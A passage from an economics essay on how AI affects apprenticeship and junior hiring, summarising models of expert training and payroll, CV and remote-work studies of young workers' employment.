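The last column of the table shows the opposite result, which Ide derives from the same model. Once AI has halved the supervision each project needs, the best expert runs two projects with two novices on each, and so trains four people instead of three. The next generation is better than it would have been without AI. What matters is the total number of novices an expert trains:

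novices per expert = novices per project ÷ share of her time that each project takes

If AI cuts the number of novices on a project from three to two, the best experts will train more people than before only if it also cuts their supervision time per project by more than a third. Ide thinks it may not do this in two situations. The AI may be only slightly better than the novices it replaces, and so save the expert little time. Or the expert's time may depend mainly on the slowest parts of a project, which novices still do. For example, a partner who has to wait for a junior's analysis before she can advise the client saves little time when AI summarises the contracts in seconds.

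Other changes would help. A technology that creates new tasks for novices leads the best experts to hire more novices. With fewer novices per expert, each novice could get more attention. In Ide's model, automating work that teaches nothing doesn't harm learning, as long as the expert still needs novices for the work that does teach. For example, stapling invoices together probably taught the clerk nothing, but matching them taught her which bills to distrust.

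### When training stops paying

Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, are less reassuring about work that teaches nothing, because such work can still pay for training. In their model, one expert trains one apprentice. If she taught him everything at once, he would leave right away, so she teaches slowly. He accepts low pay as long as what he has left to learn is worth more to him than the higher wage he could earn elsewhere. She keeps teaching as long as his cheap work is worth more to her than the time she gives up.

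Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that AI changes apprenticeships in two ways. First, an apprentice's work is worth nothing to the expert until he can do better than AI does alone, so a junior lawyer has to start with more advanced work. She bills more for it but finishes her training sooner, which leaves the firm less time to profit from her. Second, a fully trained lawyer who uses AI well can produce more than before, so a junior has more to learn and more reason to stay until she has learned it.

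Garicano and Rayo compare the two with what they call the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant e (about 2.72), the apprenticeship is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. If the ratio is lower, the apprenticeship may still be profitable, but there is no such guarantee.

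Suppose a novice accounts clerk who can just beat an AI agent does work worth $50,000 a year, and a fully trained clerk who uses AI does work worth $150,000. The ratio is 3, so training is safe. If a better agent raises these values to $80,000 and $180,000, the ratio falls to 2.25, even though the trained clerk is more productive than before and still produces $100,000 more than the novice. To keep the ratio at 3, the trained clerk's work would have to be worth $240,000.

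If the bargain fails, somebody else has to pay for the training. Rayo suggests that apprentices could commit to working for lower pay for an extended period after they finish, or that governments could offer grants and loans. Garicano points to Singapore, which refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs to firms that provide certified training. Ide's model implies that subsidies should go to junior jobs with good mentors, since simply keeping up the number of juniors could leave many of them without good mentors.

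### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known figures on junior employment come from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees of the same firms each month until June 2026, and ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent.

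Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose. Exposed young workers did not leave their jobs more often than others, but firms hired fewer of them, as one would expect if the routine work that used to pay for a beginner's training had lost its value. The drop was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Starting salaries for young recruits show no clear link with exposure, so juniors do not seem to be keeping these jobs by accepting lower pay.

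Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, even after accounting for education. But they measured tacit knowledge mainly by how much experience and on-the-job training an occupation requires, which is a rough guide to what people know but cannot put into words.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compared firms instead of occupations, using the online CVs of about 65 million American workers. The study counted a firm as having adopted generative AI if it had advertised for someone to build the technology into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at these firms as at others. It then fell by about 9 per cent relative to the others within six quarters, again mainly because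 of slower hiring. Senior employment showed no such drop.

Their May 2026 revision also examines job advertisements. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in these firms' advertisements for juniors, and tasks usually done by seniors did not measurably replace them. This is some evidence against the idea that juniors will simply start with more senior work, though job advertisements leave out much of what people end up doing.

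Junior employment began to fall in early 2023, which is surprising because ChatGPT had been out for only months and AI could do far less than it can now. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to take over the work soon, and that the fall may prove temporary if firms expected too much. AI's rapid progress since then makes a temporary fall less likely. Even a temporary fall would leave a gap, because a 23-year-old whom nobody hires in 2026 won't have fifteen years' experience in 2041. How much that gap matters will depend on how many experienced workers firms need by then.

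### What else could explain it

Other studies have found mixed results. ProMarket reports that Swedish employers with high exposure to AI have also cut hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds, while departures have changed much less. Ide lists several studies with different results. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had spread widely with little measurable effect on earnings. In Brazil, de Souza found that AI displaced young workers in administrative jobs but helped those in production. In the United States, Johnston and Makridis found gains in employment and wages for younger workers.

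The American payroll result also has weak points, most of which Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. When they compare only the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that difference to 9 points, which could more easily be due to chance. If something other than AI has reduced young graduates' employment, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic, the lower figure is closer to the truth. But AI is best at the codified knowledge that people learn in college, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

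Frank and colleagues have documented that occupations exposed to AI were already losing ground before ChatGPT. These occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, then slipped back. Of their fall of about 30 points since mid-2020, 13 points only reversed the earlier gain. By November 2022 they were back roughly where they had been in 2018 and 2019, so a simple return to normal should have stopped there, but the decline has continued for more than three years.

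The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024 was only about 2 points and could be zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show differences of more than 20 points. They differ most on education, health and public administration. The 19 per cent figure should not be applied to the whole country, but the evidence for office work like the clerk's is stronger than the national average suggests.

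Remote work is the most interesting rival explanation because it also works through learning. If juniors learn less when they don't sit beside their colleagues, firms that allow remote work have less reason to hire them. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. In the payroll data, accounting for it only narrows the gap from 18 points to 15, and the gap also appears among jobs that are hard to do from home. The AI-exposed jobs in that group include bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements, which may explain the disagreement. Remote work and AI could both be reducing junior hiring.

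### What juniors learn from the next desk

Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, measured some of this learning directly. They studied software engineers at a large American online retailer, where colleagues must review each piece of code and leave written comments before it goes live. Some teams sat together in one building, and others were spread over two or more. Everyone worked apart once the offices closed in 2020, so the researchers could see what the teams that had sat together lost.

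Before the offices closed, engineers who sat with their whole team received about 24 per cent more comments on their code than those whose teams were split between two buildings on the same campus. Most of that advantage disappeared after the closure, and the estimated effect of sitting together was 18.3 per cent. A disproportionate share of the lost comments were useful ones. Working in buildings ten minutes' walk apart reduced feedback as much as working several states apart. Adding even one teammate based elsewhere reduced feedback between people who still sat side by side, perhaps because the whole team then met online.

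After the firm required engineers to return to the office three days a week, those whose teams sat together became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a bug than those on scattered teams. Younger and newer engineers gained about twice as much as the average. Engineers who had spent longer on teams that sat together also kept writing better code after everyone went remote, so they had learned something lasting and not just had their mistakes caught.

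Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates. The firm also lost some of the benefit of the training, because engineers who had trained on teams that sat together were more likely to leave for better jobs while the offices were closed, as Becker would have predicted. The firm shifted towards hiring older workers during the closure and back towards younger ones afterwards. A single firm can bring in experience this way, but only if another firm has trained the person.

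In national data, Emanuel and colleagues estimate that remote work accounts for 64 per cent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. In jobs that can be done remotely, the gap between young and older graduates opened before generative AI spread. AI can therefore explain less of the early damage, though their figures end well before the payroll data do. They did not test what happens when juniors ask an AI model instead of the engineer at the next desk.

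Nobody has yet tracked whether the juniors whom AI displaces end up with worse mentors, although Ide's argument depends on it. The press has reported that graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Ide also cites evidence from earlier shocks that first jobs have lasting effects. Economists who finished their doctorates in a bad year started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. Young Spaniards whose first job was at a large firm went on to earn more, apparently partly because they learned more there. But a smaller firm is not necessarily a worse place to learn. For example, a beginner at the clerk's employer would have only one person to learn from, but that person knows every supplier.
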